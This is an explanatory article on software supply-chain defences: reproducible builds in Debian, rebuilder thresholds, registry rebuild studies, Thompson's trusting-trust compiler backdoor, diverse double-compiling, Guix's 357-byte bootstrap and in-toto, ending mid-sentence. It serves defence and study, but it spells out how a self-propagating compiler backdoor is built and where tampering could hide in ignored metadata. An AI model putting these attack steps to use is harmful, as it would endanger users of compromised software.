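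Many of the fixes take only a line or two, such as using the agreed date instead of the current time. Volunteers from the Reproducible Builds project often write them. Chris Lamb, for example, sent Debian 23 patches in May 2026. But if no volunteer fixes a new package, its maintainer can no longer ignore the fact that it doesn't build reproducibly.

Compiled programs on Linux usually contain a build ID, a fingerprint that can change when the debugging information changes. Debian moves that information into a separate package, which the automatic comparison currently leaves out. Gevers admits that a maintainer may then see two programs that differ only in their build IDs, with nothing in diffoscope's report to explain why. A volunteer could reasonably find this annoying, but the exceptions and the protection for older packages seem to keep the burden fairly low. The work also has other benefits.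 When one commenter's company made its builds reproducible, it found that every release had been revealing the developers' login names.

### Who rebuilds Debian, and who acts on the results

In May 2026, Levsen said there were five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian. The Debian Wiki names five operators, four of them with a public address. The five include reproduce.debian.net, the companies Visar Systems and Evolix, and cen, who had found the problem with grep. Levsen would like more people to join, and asked the audience in Hamburg whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. The release team currently comes close to doing that, because the migration rule depends only on results from reproduce.debian.net.

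Most users' computers don't check the results from any of these rebuilders. Debian's package manager, apt, verifies signatures and hashes, but not whether anyone else has built the same file.

Users can install a program called debian-repro-status, which checks whether each package on their computer has been reproduced. In Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages had not been, so the system was 97.35% reproducible. Since June 2026 the program has been able to query several rebuilders at once. But Debian warns in the package's description that it gives no security guarantee, because it only checks packages that are already on the computer, by which time a malicious one could already have run.

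kpcyrd wrote repro-threshold for people who want to check packages before installing them. It sits between apt and the download server and queries the user's chosen rebuilders about each package. The user decides how many of them must confirm the file (kpcyrd, 2025, *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*). This puts into practice Lamb and Zacchiroli's idea of a short list of trusted rebuilders.

Requiring more confirmations makes it harder to get a bad package installed, but it also makes it easier for failures to block a genuine one. If a user trusts N rebuilders and requires X confirmations, an attacker who has already got a bad package past apt also needs X rebuilders to falsely confirm it. But the user can't install a genuine package if N − X + 1 rebuilders are offline or get a different result. With five rebuilders and a threshold of three, the attacker needs three false confirmations, and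 three failures block a genuine package. If the threshold is five, a single rebuilder that is down for maintenance blocks every installation.

A strict threshold would also block some security updates. In May, rebuilders had reproduced only about 83% of trixie's security updates, so a computer that refused the rest would have missed roughly one in six. For most people, an unpatched security hole is probably a bigger danger than a hacked buildd. *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, the program's documentation on Docs.rs, calls the program "very experimental" and says nobody can yet run a complete Debian computer on reproducible packages alone. Users can therefore list packages to trust blindly, and kpcyrd gives the Linux kernel as an example of one that may need it. The documentation also warns that the chosen rebuilders can see which packages a user is interested in.

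Small systems are closer to being fully reproducible. In June 2026 Reproducible Builds (2026) reported that the standard container image of Debian unstable, a minimal system that developers build their own software on, was 100% reproducible. The same report links to a demonstration of repro-threshold that queries two rebuilders about every package. In that demonstration, a package can be installed only if it and all the packages it depends on, including indirect ones, are reproducible. Debian's *rust-repro-threshold (0.1.1-1)* page shows the program in forky and unstable, but users have to install it and turn it on themselves.

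### Checking the source package

A rebuild starts from Debian's source package and does not check whether its contents are right. Maintainers usually make this package by adding Debian's files to a source code archive published by the program's developers. If someone altered the code at that point, every rebuild would still match Debian's binary package.

In March 2026 the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum announced debaudit, a service that checks this earlier step. One check tests whether the archive of original code in Debian is the one that the original developers published. The other tests whether the source package matches the Git repository where its Debian maintainer says the packaging is done. If a maintainer, or an intruder using the maintainer's account, added code to the archive on its way into Debian, the archive would fail the first check.

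The xz backdoor would probably have passed both checks. Part of it was missing from xz's Git repository and existed only in the archives that the attacker published as official releases. Debian's copy matched those archives exactly, and the import into Debian contained the same malicious code. To notice anything wrong, someone would have had to compare the published archive with xz's own repository. Even then, a difference would not have been suspicious in itself, because developers routinely add generated files to an archive before releasing it.

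## Rebuilding packages that their authors built

Anyone who rebuilds a Debian package can start from its .buildinfo file. The registries npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby) have no equivalent, because authors upload files they built themselves. To repeat such a build, an outsider first has to work out which source code version, tools and commands the author used. Solarin and colleagues call a package verifiable if an outsider can recover enough of this information to build an equivalent, though not necessarily identical, copy.

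The information available for rebuilding a package is often poor. Depending on the registry, between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages have no valid link to their source code. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in Java. It examined 1,198 of the most used packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry, and found a matching commit (a saved state of the source code in Git) for 80% of them, but a visible automated release process for only 16%. For 39%, the details of the release run were gone because GitHub deletes them after 90 days. Eighty-seven packages were released before their authors committed the code.

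### Working out how a package was built

Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that tries to verify packages without human help, and ran it on the latest versions of 34,005 packages. The program first looks for the commit that each package was built from. It takes the commit from the package's attestation if there is one, or from a file that many Rust packages contain. Otherwise it looks for a Git tag that matches the version number. If there is none, it searches for the version number in commits from seven days before the upload to two days after it. As a last resort, it takes the newest commit before the upload.

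The program then reads the project's configuration files to find out which build tools and libraries it needs, installs them, sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH and runs the registry's standard build command, such as "npm pack". It doesn't run the author's own release script, partly because an attacker may have tampered with it. Finally, it compares the new file with the published one and reports the strictest level at which they match:

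- L1: the two files are identical, byte for byte.
- L2: the packages contain the same files with the same contents, but details of the archive differ, such as timestamps, file order, compression or permissions.
- L3: the remaining differences are all on a fixed list of things that Solarin and colleagues consider non-executable, such as generated package metadata.

They also define L4, for packages whose code differs but behaves the same. They did not test for L4 because no method can reliably decide for every package whether differing code behaves the same. They count a package as verified if it reaches L1, L2 or L3.

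The table shows the results for 18,000 packages without attestations, 4,500 from each registry. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Verified, as a share of completed rebuilds | Verified, as a share of all sampled packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

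The paper's main result, that 53–87% of packages verify, therefore leaves out every package that the program could not rebuild at all. For the whole sample, Solarin and colleagues report 25% to 80%, and the high end presumably comes from packages with attestations. Even the figures in the last column are too high for the registries as a whole, because the sample excludes packages with no link to a public repository. But a better program would verify some of the packages that this one could not.

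Packages with attestations do better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds finished, and the program verified 73.2% of those. But when Solarin and colleagues ran the program on the same packages without the attestations, the share it verified fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on RubyGems it rose slightly. Projects that publish attestations probably had tidier builds already.

### Why the copies differ

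To find out why rebuilt files were not identical, two of the researchers examined 48 packages by hand and listed the causes. An AI coding agent then diagnosed 134 more. For each diagnosis, it had to correct the suspected cause and check whether the match improved. All of these packages had attestations, so the causes may be different for packages without them.

The agent found 185 causes, since some packages had several. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or library. For example, one author had built the Python package tidesurf with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C. The project didn't specify a version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different C code. In 38 cases the author's release script had changed the source before the build, for example by filling in the version number. In another 28 the script had created files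 that the standard build command does not.

To fix mismatches, Solarin and colleagues tried running the authors' scripts for 210 packages, but this turned only one mismatch into an exact match. That one worked because the script specified the version of the build tools, which their program had guessed wrong. For most packages, then, a record of the tool versions would probably help more than the script.

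A package's build tool affects whether a rebuild matches much more than its size or popularity does. On PyPI, many packages built with hatchling match at L1 or L2, while packages built with the older setup.py script can rarely be verified at all. Packages that include compiled C or Rust code also do badly, because their contents depend on the compiler and its settings. Rust packages on Crates.io do well because they are mostly source code, packed in a standard way.

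### OSS Rebuild

OSS Rebuild, a project from Google's open-source security team, repeats other people's builds and publishes the results. Suozzo (2025) explains in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* that the project works out likely build instructions for a package, runs them, and compares the result with the published file after removing differences such as compression settings. If the two match, Google signs an attestation for the published file and includes the instructions so anyone can repeat the build. If the automation fails, people can write the instructions by hand.

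Google's OSS Rebuild doesn't require package authors to do anything. In a 2026 talk, Suozzo pointed out that they can even release a package from a laptop, and if Google can rebuild it, their users still get an attestation from a builder they may trust. But according to the project's page, it covers only the most popular packages in each registry.

Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with their own program on 600 popular packages, half of which OSS Rebuild already covered. Their program verified 331 packages and OSS Rebuild verified 158. Much of the difference came from Rust packages that OSS Rebuild didn't cover, none of which it verified. On the npm packages it covered, OSS Rebuild verified 46% and their program 39%, because "npm pack" alone can't reproduce JavaScript that the author has bundled or translated. The researchers say they tested only one version of OSS Rebuild and may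 not have configured it fully.

Java has a volunteer counterpart called Reproducible Central, whose contributors write most of the build instructions by hand. Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) report in *AROMA+* that it had attempted 8,660 releases, while Maven Central held more than 10 million. They tried to automate the work, using one random release from each of about 480,000 projects. Automatic rebuilding was feasible for 32% of packages, and 12% of those, roughly 4% of the total, were fully reproducible. This is much lower than for the other registries, partly because a random sample includes many old packages whose authors never thought about reproducibility.

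OSS Rebuild has also begun to monitor builds as they run. Suozzo said that the xz backdoor prompted this, because the compromised Debian package had been fully reproducible. The system records which programs run, which files they read and write, and what they download. It would have shown the xz build reading test files even though tests were turned off, which earlier versions had not done. It would also have shown "head", a program that prints the start of a file, writing a file of machine code, which normally only a compiler does. Suozzo acknowledged that these signs are easier to spot in hindsight. An attacker who knows the rules could also try to avoid them, but even a simple rule could flag a suspicious build that everyone can reproduce.

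### Identical or merely equivalent

Whether a rebuild has to match exactly makes a large difference. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tested this on PyPI with two rebuilding tools, OSS Rebuild and Oracle's macaron. They started with 12,180 releases of popular packages and removed those with compiled components, which left 10,449. Dietrich and White then compared the rebuilt wheels with the published ones, because most Python users install a package as a wheel, a ready-to-use zip archive.

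| | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0% of attempted) | 5,908 (56.5% of attempted) |
| Identical, byte for byte | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilt) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilt) |
| Rebuilt from source code shown to match | 5,960 (83.9% of rebuilt) | 5,541 (93.8% of rebuilt) |
| Equivalent | 3,588 (60.2% of those with matching source) | 4,374 (78.9% of those with matching source) |

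The percentages for identical and equivalent wheels have different denominators, so the counts are better for comparison. Accepting equivalent wheels gives three to four times as many matches as requiring identical ones, but the matches are still only 34% of the releases attempted with macaron and 42% of those attempted with OSS Rebuild.

Finding the right source code was a problem here too, even with an attestation. The attestation for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a testing library, named the commit that had started the release process. The project changed its version number in a later commit, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead. Oracle has since fixed this in macaron.

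Dietrich and White wrote a tool called daleq4py to decide whether two wheels are equivalent. It turns each wheel into a list of facts, such as the hash of every file and the value of every metadata field. It then applies rules that remove or standardise details that shouldn't affect how the package behaves. Two wheels count as equivalent exactly when the resulting lists are the same.

Suppose two wheels differ only in the version of setuptools, a common build tool, used to build them. Their WHEEL files differ because they name the build tool and its version. Their RECORD files, which list the hashes of the other files, therefore differ too. daleq4py ignores the tool's name if the tool is on a list of trusted build tools. It also ignores RECORD, because it has already computed the hashes itself. In Python code, it ignores comments and formatting. It saves the rules behind each fact so that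 a person can check why it accepted a pair.

The main benefit of accepting equivalent wheels is far fewer false alarms. With exact matching, 4,777 of OSS Rebuild's 5,908 rebuilt wheels would need an explanation, and a real attack could easily go unnoticed among them. Rebuilders can also use a different version of a build tool than the author did, so a match no longer depends on everyone trusting the same one. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) makes this point about Java compilers and describes how a similar tool matched packages on Maven Central with independent builds by Google and Oracle.

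### What an attacker could hide

An attacker could hide a change in anything a comparison ignores. L2 ignores permissions and file order, but these give an attacker little room because the contents of every file still have to match.

L3 is riskier. One file on its list, METADATA, tells Python's installer which other packages to fetch. Someone who controlled the build could add a malicious package there without changing any of the code. As Solarin and colleagues describe L3, a package that differed only in this file would still pass. Their list also includes generated files called \_version.py, which usually contain just a version number but are ordinary Python code that runs when the package loads it. If the comparison ignores the whole file, an attacker could put any code there. Solarin and colleagues treat an L3 match as evidence that a package corresponds to its source, not as proof that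 the ignored differences are harmless.

daleq4py is more careful about both. It compares the lists of required packages after removing differences in things like capital letters and quotation marks, so an added package would show up. It also compares the code in every Python file. An attacker could still hide text in a comment, but the text would do nothing unless some other code read and ran it, and adding that code would break the match.

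An attacker might instead target the comparison tool. daleq4py stores its own hashes under names that begin with "@", and a malicious wheel could include metadata with the same names to look like a harmless one. The tool renames such entries and prints a warning. Its rules could also contain mistakes. Dietrich and White say that the rules remove only information that doesn't affect behaviour, but they checked this by reviewing the rules, not with a computer-checked proof.

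Exact matching avoids all of this, because people comparing hashes don't need to agree on which differences matter. But it would leave most packages on PyPI unverified. Accepting equivalent files therefore seems worth the extra risk if the comparison covers everything the installer or the program uses. Solarin and colleagues suggest that package managers could let users require a certain level before installing a package. A cautious organisation might accept L2 automatically and have someone look at the differences in an L3 match.

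Another option is to install the rebuilt copy. Google and Oracle distribute their own builds of Java packages. Users who install these builds are not affected by tampering in the author's build, but they have to trust Google's or Oracle's build instead. An equivalence check is still useful, because customers want to know that the replacement behaves like the original.

### Old builds stop working

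A package that anyone can rebuild today may be impossible to rebuild in a few years. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*. F-Droid is an app store for open-source Android apps. It builds apps from source itself, and it publishes some of them only if its build matches the developer's. A separate server has been repeating F-Droid's builds since 2018.

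Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as byte-for-byte identical. They succeeded with 15,831 (84%), and 94% of those still gave the same bytes, so about 79% of the original group passed. Older versions did much worse, and only about half of those from five years ago could still be tested.

Most of the failed builds failed because something they needed was no longer available, while the builds themselves had hardly become less deterministic. Missing dependencies, mostly libraries no longer available where the build expected them, caused 76% of the failures. In another 10%, the app's own source code had disappeared. Hassanshahi and colleagues found the same problem with Java. Of the 11 packages that an earlier project had rebuilt and they could not, 10 failed because a library was missing.

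F-Droid had not recorded the build environments either. It built each app on whatever version of Debian its servers were running, which determined the version of Java. Nanni and colleagues had to guess the Debian version from each app's release date. They also had to run old copies of F-Droid's build software, because the current one doesn't work on the oldest Debian version. An ordinary user rebuilding an old app would probably have had less success. By contrast, some of the same researchers could still rebuild more than 99% of packages from Nix after several years, in an earlier study. Nix is a package manager that specifies every input of a build exactly.

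Checks made long after a release are hard to interpret. If an app matched in 2021 and no longer does, someone may have replaced the file, or the rebuild may have used a different library. If the build doesn't finish, there is nothing to compare. Rebuilders therefore have the best chance of catching an attack if they check soon after a release, while the tools and libraries are still available. A signed report from that time remains useful after the build has stopped working.

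Nanni and colleagues recommend that developers archive the source code of an app and all its dependencies, and that F-Droid record the exact versions used in each build. F-Droid has started to point some apps' source links to Software Heritage, a long-term archive of source code, but has not yet done this for its build instructions.

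## Backdoors hidden in the compiler

Rebuilders who recreate the original build environment use the same compiler binary, so a backdoor in that binary can spread to all their builds without causing a mismatch.

Cleaning up the compiler's source code may not remove the backdoor. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing copy of the compiler to build the next one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, describes how an attacker could use this dependence to pass a backdoor from one copy to the next.

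### Thompson's attack

Thompson started with a harmless example of a compiler binary that holds information missing from its source. C programmers write special characters as codes that begin with a backslash, such as \n for a new line. Suppose the developers of a C compiler want to add \v for the vertical tab. They can't use \v in the compiler's own source yet, because the existing binary would reject it. Instead they write 11, the ASCII code for a vertical tab, then compile the source and install the new binary. Now they can replace the 11 with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler binary builds it into the next.

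An attacker can do the same with malicious code:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that looks for Unix's login program. Whenever the compiler compiles that program, it adds a second password that only the attacker knows.
2. The attacker adds more code that looks for the source of the compiler itself. Whenever the compiler compiles a clean copy of its own source, it puts both pieces of malicious code back in.
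3. The attacker compiles this source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program now looks clean, but the infected compiler still inserts the backdoor when it compiles the login program, and it produces another infected compiler when it compiles its own source.

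The second piece has to reproduce itself. As a puzzle, programmers have long written programs that print their own source code. Thompson's solution stores most of the program's text as data and prints it twice, once as data and once as code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code, including a backdoor for the login program.

Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked. Wheeler (2009) writes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson also altered the disassembler, a tool that shows machine code in readable form, to hide the backdoor, and that nobody ever detected the attack. But the programmer thaliaarchi writes in *Trusting Trust* that someone noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. A mistake in the backdoor caused this growth, so it would be risky to count on catching a more careful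 attacker this way.

Thompson got the idea from a 1974 Air Force study of the Multics operating system by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Attackers have also targeted real compilers. Wheeler mentions Induc, a 2009 virus that modified Delphi compiler installations so that they infected every program they compiled.

Most attackers have easier options. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, only had to replace one source file during the build. But a backdoor in a popular compiler could reach far more programs and last for many years.

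### Why the rebuilders would all agree

Suppose Debian's copy of the GCC compiler had a backdoor like Thompson's. The .buildinfo file for the login program would list that version of GCC, and ten rebuilders in ten countries would all download it from Debian's archive of old packages. They would all build a login program with the same backdoor, and their hashes would match the official one. The matching hashes would be good evidence that nobody had tampered with the official build of the login program, but no evidence about whether GCC had a backdoor.

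Rebuilding GCC from clean source doesn't help if the rebuilders compile it with the infected copy, which produces the same infected binary again. Compiler developers often have a compiler compile itself repeatedly and check that the result stops changing. This finds many accidental errors, but a malicious compiler can pass the check too. Switching to an older version of GCC only helps if it dates from before the attack.

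### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's test uses a second compiler with a different history. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a short post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions, gave a formal proof and tried it on real compilers.

The simplest case is a compiler that its developers built with an earlier build of the same source. Call the published source S, the suspect binary A and the second compiler T. The test then goes as follows:

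1. Compile S with A. The result should be A again. If it isn't, the tester probably has the wrong source or build settings and should sort that out first.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B.
3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B will almost certainly be different files, because T translates C code into machine code in its own way. But both should behave as S specifies. Wheeler compares this to using two different compilers on a program that prints the result of 2+2. The two compiled files differ, but both print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so its output is machine code, and A and B should produce the same bytes when given the same source.

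With X(S) standing for the file that compiler X produces from S, the two cases are:

    honest compiler:    A = A(S) = B(S) = C
    infected compiler:  A = A(S), but B(S) = C is different

If A is infected, it reinserts the backdoor when it compiles S. T has no code for inserting that backdoor, so B and C are both clean. An infected compiler can pass step 1, so the mismatch appears only in step 4.

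If the developers built A with a different compiler, or with an older version of the same one, the tester needs that compiler's source too. T compiles that source in step 2, and the resulting compiler compiles S in step 3.

The test works only if T compiles S correctly, including any non-standard language features that S uses. The compiler described by S also has to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The tester needs an operating system and a comparison program that don't interfere with the result, and has to make sure that the copy of A under test is the one people run.

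T can be slow, and it only needs to compile one program. It can even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect the test. To fool the tester, an attacker would have to put a backdoor in T that changes the result in exactly the same way as the one in A.

That would be difficult, because the attacker usually doesn't know which compiler the tester will choose. The tester could use one that is older than A, repeat the test with several others, or write a new one and keep it secret. Wheeler concludes that the defender has the advantage here, which is unusual in computer security. This seems right for C, which has many compilers. For a language with only one, somebody would first have to write or adapt another.

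As with any rebuild, the source could be malicious even if the files match. An attacker could add a backdoor to the source of one release and remove it from the next, hoping nobody reads the infected source. If developers use the infected release to build the next one, the backdoor can survive in the new binary. Wheeler therefore recommends testing every release before using it as a compiler.

### What Wheeler tested

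Wheeler's first test was on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. The results didn't match, even though nobody had tampered with anything. A bug in tcc made it use longer instructions than necessary after compiling itself. tcc also left two bytes unset when it stored certain numbers, so those bytes varied with the environment. Once Wheeler had worked around both problems, the files were identical.

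Wheeler then tested two small Lisp compilers based on work by Wolfgang Goerigk, one of which was deliberately malicious. Both compiled an ordinary program correctly and could reproduce themselves from the clean source. Wheeler's test produced a file identical to the clean compiler but different from the malicious one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which a clean compiler does not need.

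GCC was a much larger test. Wheeler first hoped to check the copy distributed with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora hadn't kept enough information about how that copy was built. So he built the C compiler from GCC 3.0.4 himself and checked it with Intel's compiler, icc. The files differed again because GCC's build scripts had copied a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, which took a long time to discover. After he fixed this, the results matched bit for bit.

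The GCC test shows that the method works on a large, widely used compiler. It doesn't show that the copies people were using were clean, because Wheeler tested one he had built for the purpose. He also left out the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program. The test would probably be easier to apply to a distributed compiler now, because Debian's .buildinfo files record much of the information that Fedora's developers had not kept.

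### Growing a compiler from 357 bytes

Another approach is to avoid starting from a large compiler binary. Software is bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on a binary "seed" that nobody can build from source. Most Linux distributions depend on one, because they need a working compiler and other tools before they can compile anything.

GNU Guix, the package manager that Bitcoin's developers use for their builds, has gone furthest in shrinking its seed. It used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made programs, which the manual page *The Full-Source Bootstrap* calls "next to impossible" to check. Guix's developers had cut the seed to about 60 MiB by 2020, according to the project's *Guix Further Reduces Bootstrap Seed to 25%*.

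In April 2023, GNU Guix replaced its remaining compiler binaries with a single 357-byte program. The project's announcement, *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), reports that the builds of more than 22,000 packages now start from that program.

The program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. Its own source lists its 357 bytes with comments. For example, one line contains the digits 58 and a comment identifying them as the processor instruction POP_EAX. hex0 ignores the comment and writes the single byte 58. A person who knows the processor's instructions can therefore check the entire source. Guix's developers count the seed as source code because the source and the binary are two ways of writing the same bytes.

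From there, each program builds the next:

- hex0 builds a series of small tools, which lead to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
- M2-Planet builds Mes, an interpreter for the Scheme language written in about 5,000 lines of C.
- Mes runs a C compiler written in Scheme, which builds a version of tcc, the compiler from Wheeler's first test.
- tcc is used to build an old version of GCC, and further steps lead to newer versions and the rest of the system.

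The old version of GCC is necessary because, since version 4.8, released in 2013, GCC has required a C++ compiler to build it. Without a preserved version that a C compiler can build, the chain of compilers would have a gap.

A compiler built this way could also serve as the second compiler in Wheeler's test. Its binary doesn't descend from the ones that distributions have passed from release to release, so it is unlikely to have inherited the same backdoor.

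The full chain covers 32-bit and 64-bit PCs, but Guix's manual lists ARM support as unfinished. GNU Guix (2022) already listed a 526-byte seed for 64-bit ARM, so the seed is not the main obstacle. In GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), a developer working on 64-bit ARM explained in June that GCC only gained official support for it in version 4.8, the first version to need C++. Another group had added support to version 4.7, and the developer had got the chain working with that, but was still using some ready-made tools as shortcuts.

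Few other systems start from such a small seed. In GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025), one developer could name only Guix and live-bootstrap, a separate project that builds a working operating system. StageX, a toolchain distributed as container images, also starts from hex0, according to slides from the Linux Security Summit (2026).

A tiny seed still leaves a lot of source code to check. In *Reviewing live-bootstrap*, Faase (2025) puts that project's seed at 280 bytes but notes that the project depends on many other sources. Faase spent two years studying its first stage and writing documentation to help others review it.

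### What users still have to trust

Guix's 357-byte seed doesn't include everything that runs during the build. In 2023, the developers were still using a prebuilt 25 MiB copy of Guile, another Scheme interpreter, to run the first steps. That copy was more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. A malicious copy could change the files as it built them, so users still had to trust it. They also had to trust the Linux kernel that the build ran on.

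live-bootstrap can avoid starting from a ready-made kernel by using a small program called builder-hex0. According to stage0-posix's *stage0 posix*, the documentation for the tools that start from hex0, this solves the problem down to the firmware, the software built into a computer's hardware. But live-bootstrap's own documentation says that people still need other software to prepare the files before they start, and calls this an unsolved problem.

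Someone also has to read the seed, and the computer that displays it could conceal a backdoor in it, as Thompson's disassembler did. Checking the seed on several unrelated computers makes this much less likely. According to notes from a 2017 Reproducible Builds workshop, people can never completely eliminate the need to trust the seed.

Thompson warned that the same kind of backdoor would be almost impossible to find in microcode, the instructions inside a processor that control how it works. Wheeler points out that microcode and firmware are software, so people could test them in the same way if they had the source. Chips are harder to test, because comparing two of them might take an electron microscope, and harmless manufacturing defects could look like differences. Manufacturers also often keep the exact layout secret, even from the chip's designers. Even if one chip passed, the next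 one from the same factory could be different.

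## Signed records of each build step with in-toto

In 2016 an intruder broke into the website of Linux Mint, a desktop operating system, and redirected downloads to an altered disk image. The packages inside the image were signed, but users' computers did not check the image as a whole, and within hours the intruder controlled about a hundred machines. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues use this attack in *in-toto* (2019) to argue that securing each stage of a release separately is not enough, because an attacker can change a file between stages. Their framework, also called in-toto (Latin for "as a whole"), adds a signed record of every stage and lets the user's computer check that the records are consistent with each other.

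### Layouts, links and rules

A project owner, usually a maintainer, first writes and signs a file called the layout, which lists the steps of a release. For each step, the layout gives the public keys of the people or machines that may perform it, how many of them must perform it (the threshold), the command they should run, and rules for its input and output files. The layout also has an expiry date, which limits how long an attacker can keep offering users an old release.

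Torres-Arias and colleagues call whoever performs a step a functionary, such as a developer who approves a release or a server that compiles it. After each step, the functionary signs a record called a link, which contains the command, the hashes of the input files (materials) and output files (products), and details such as error messages.

Most of the rules limit what a step may do to files. For example, CREATE foo means that foo must not have existed before the step. MATCH connects two steps by requiring a file in one to have the same hash as the corresponding file in the other. in-toto accepts any file that no rule forbids, so its README recommends that project owners end most lists of rules with DISALLOW \*, which rejects everything the earlier rules have not accepted.

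A layout can also contain inspections, which are commands that the user's computer runs on the downloaded file. For example, an inspection can unpack the file and look for files that shouldn't be there.

### Tagging, compiling and packaging a program

Torres-Arias and colleagues illustrate the system with a small program called foo. Diana, the project owner, names three functionaries. Say that Alice tags the release, which contains the source file foo.c and a translation file, foo.po. Bob compiles foo.c into the program foo, and Clara packs foo and foo.po into foo.pkg, the file that users install. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, their links contain the following:

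| Step | Signed by | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| tag | Alice | none | foo.c (a1f3), foo.po (52be) |
| build | Bob | foo.c (a1f3) | foo (7c90) |
| package | Clara | foo (7c90), foo.po (52be) | foo.pkg (e84d) |

Diana's layout has these rules for Clara's step:

    materials:
        MATCH foo WITH PRODUCTS FROM build
        MATCH foo.po WITH PRODUCTS FROM tag
        DISALLOW *
    products:
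        CREATE foo.pkg
        DISALLOW *

A similar rule for Bob's step requires his foo.c to match the one that Alice tagged.

A user, Erik, downloads foo.pkg together with the layout and the three links. He needs Diana's public key from a source he trusts, such as his operating system. His computer then does the following:

1. It checks Diana's signature on the layout and the expiry date.
2. It discards any link without a valid signature from a functionary whom the layout names for that step, and checks that each step still has enough links.
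3. It applies the rules to the hashes in the links.
4. It runs the inspection, which unpacks foo.pkg and lists the hashes of the files inside.
5. It applies the rules again, now including the inspection, to check that foo came from Bob's step and foo.po from Alice's.

The inspection has to wait until the links have passed, so that Erik's computer doesn't run commands on a file that no functionary made.

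Suppose an attacker breaks into the server where Bob leaves the compiled program and replaces foo with a backdoored copy whose hash is d05f. Clara doesn't notice and packs it. Her link truthfully lists foo with the hash d05f as an input. All three signatures are valid, but the MATCH rule compares d05f with the 7c90 in Bob's link, and the check fails. The attacker can't change Bob's link to fit without Bob's private key. (In the paper's algorithm the MATCH rule itself fails. The version of in-toto written in the Go language leaves the mismatched file for the later rules, so the final DISALLOW \* is what rejects it.)

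### When a functionary is compromised

If the attacker takes over Bob's build machine instead, the machine can add a backdoor while compiling the clean foo.c and produce a foo with the hash 3b7e. Bob's link then lists a1f3 as the input and 3b7e as the output, with a valid signature. Clara packs that file, every rule passes, and Erik installs the backdoor. The SolarWinds attackers tampered with a build in much the same way.

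The layout still limits what the attacker can do with Bob's key, which can't be used to tag a release or change the translation file. With the key of a functionary who only runs tests, the attacker can falsely report that the tests passed but can't alter the program. With the key for a step that deletes old files, they could leave in a library with a known security hole. Diana's key is far more dangerous, because anyone who has it can sign a new layout that names their own functionaries. Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend keeping such keys offline, which is practical because project owners rarely need them.

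The in-toto paper treats a dishonest functionary the same way as a stolen key. The attacker who became a maintainer of xz would have been an authorised functionary, so the backdoor would probably have passed a layout's checks.

A project owner can make this kind of attack harder by raising the threshold. If the layout requires two people to compile foo and get the same result, an attacker who controls only Bob's machine can't produce a valid release. But two people who compile foo honestly will get the same result only if the build is reproducible.

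### Deployments and costs

Torres-Arias and colleagues describe three deployments. The most complete was at Datadog, whose agent program collects performance data from customers' servers. The agent has more than a hundred Python plug-ins, and Datadog wanted to release updates to them automatically without fully trusting its build machines.

A Datadog developer tags the source code and signs the link with a key stored on a hardware device. A build machine then packs the code into a wheel, and a separate step signs the wheel. Packing and signing are separate because packing Python code can run commands hidden in that code, and those commands should not be able to reach the signing key. When a customer installs the plug-in, an inspection unpacks the wheel and checks that its files are the ones the developer tagged. An attacker who controls the whole build system still can't add code that no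 developer signed.

This works because a wheel for a pure Python program contains the source files unchanged. An inspection can't compare C source code with machine code this way, so a project that distributes compiled programs would need a second build.

in-toto doesn't solve the problem of getting the project owner's key to users, or replacing it after a theft. Datadog used another system for this, The Update Framework (TUF), which also stops an attacker from offering customers old in-toto records indefinitely.

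The second deployment was at Control Plane, for kubesec, which checks the settings of Kubernetes (software for running programs across many machines). In-toto recorded the automatic build steps and checked the records before a new version could run. The third deployment, at Debian, used independent rebuilders.

in-toto's overhead at Datadog was modest. Its records made up 19.6% of the plug-in repository, and tracking fewer files would have reduced this to 13.6%. For most plug-ins, the records a customer had to download were less than 44% of the size of the plug-in. In the worst case they were slightly larger than the plug-in, because they covered 316 files, only 12 of which were in the package. The size of the records depends on the number of files, not the size of each file, so they should be smaller relative to the program when it has a few big files. Checking the records added less than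 0.6 seconds to each installation on a laptop.

### Thirty past incidents

To estimate how much protection this gives, Torres-Arias and colleagues collected 30 incidents from 2010 to early 2019 and considered what would have happened under each of the three deployments. In 23 of them, the attacker had apparently not obtained any signing keys, and the paper counts all 23 as harmless to all three deployments. The other seven gave different results:

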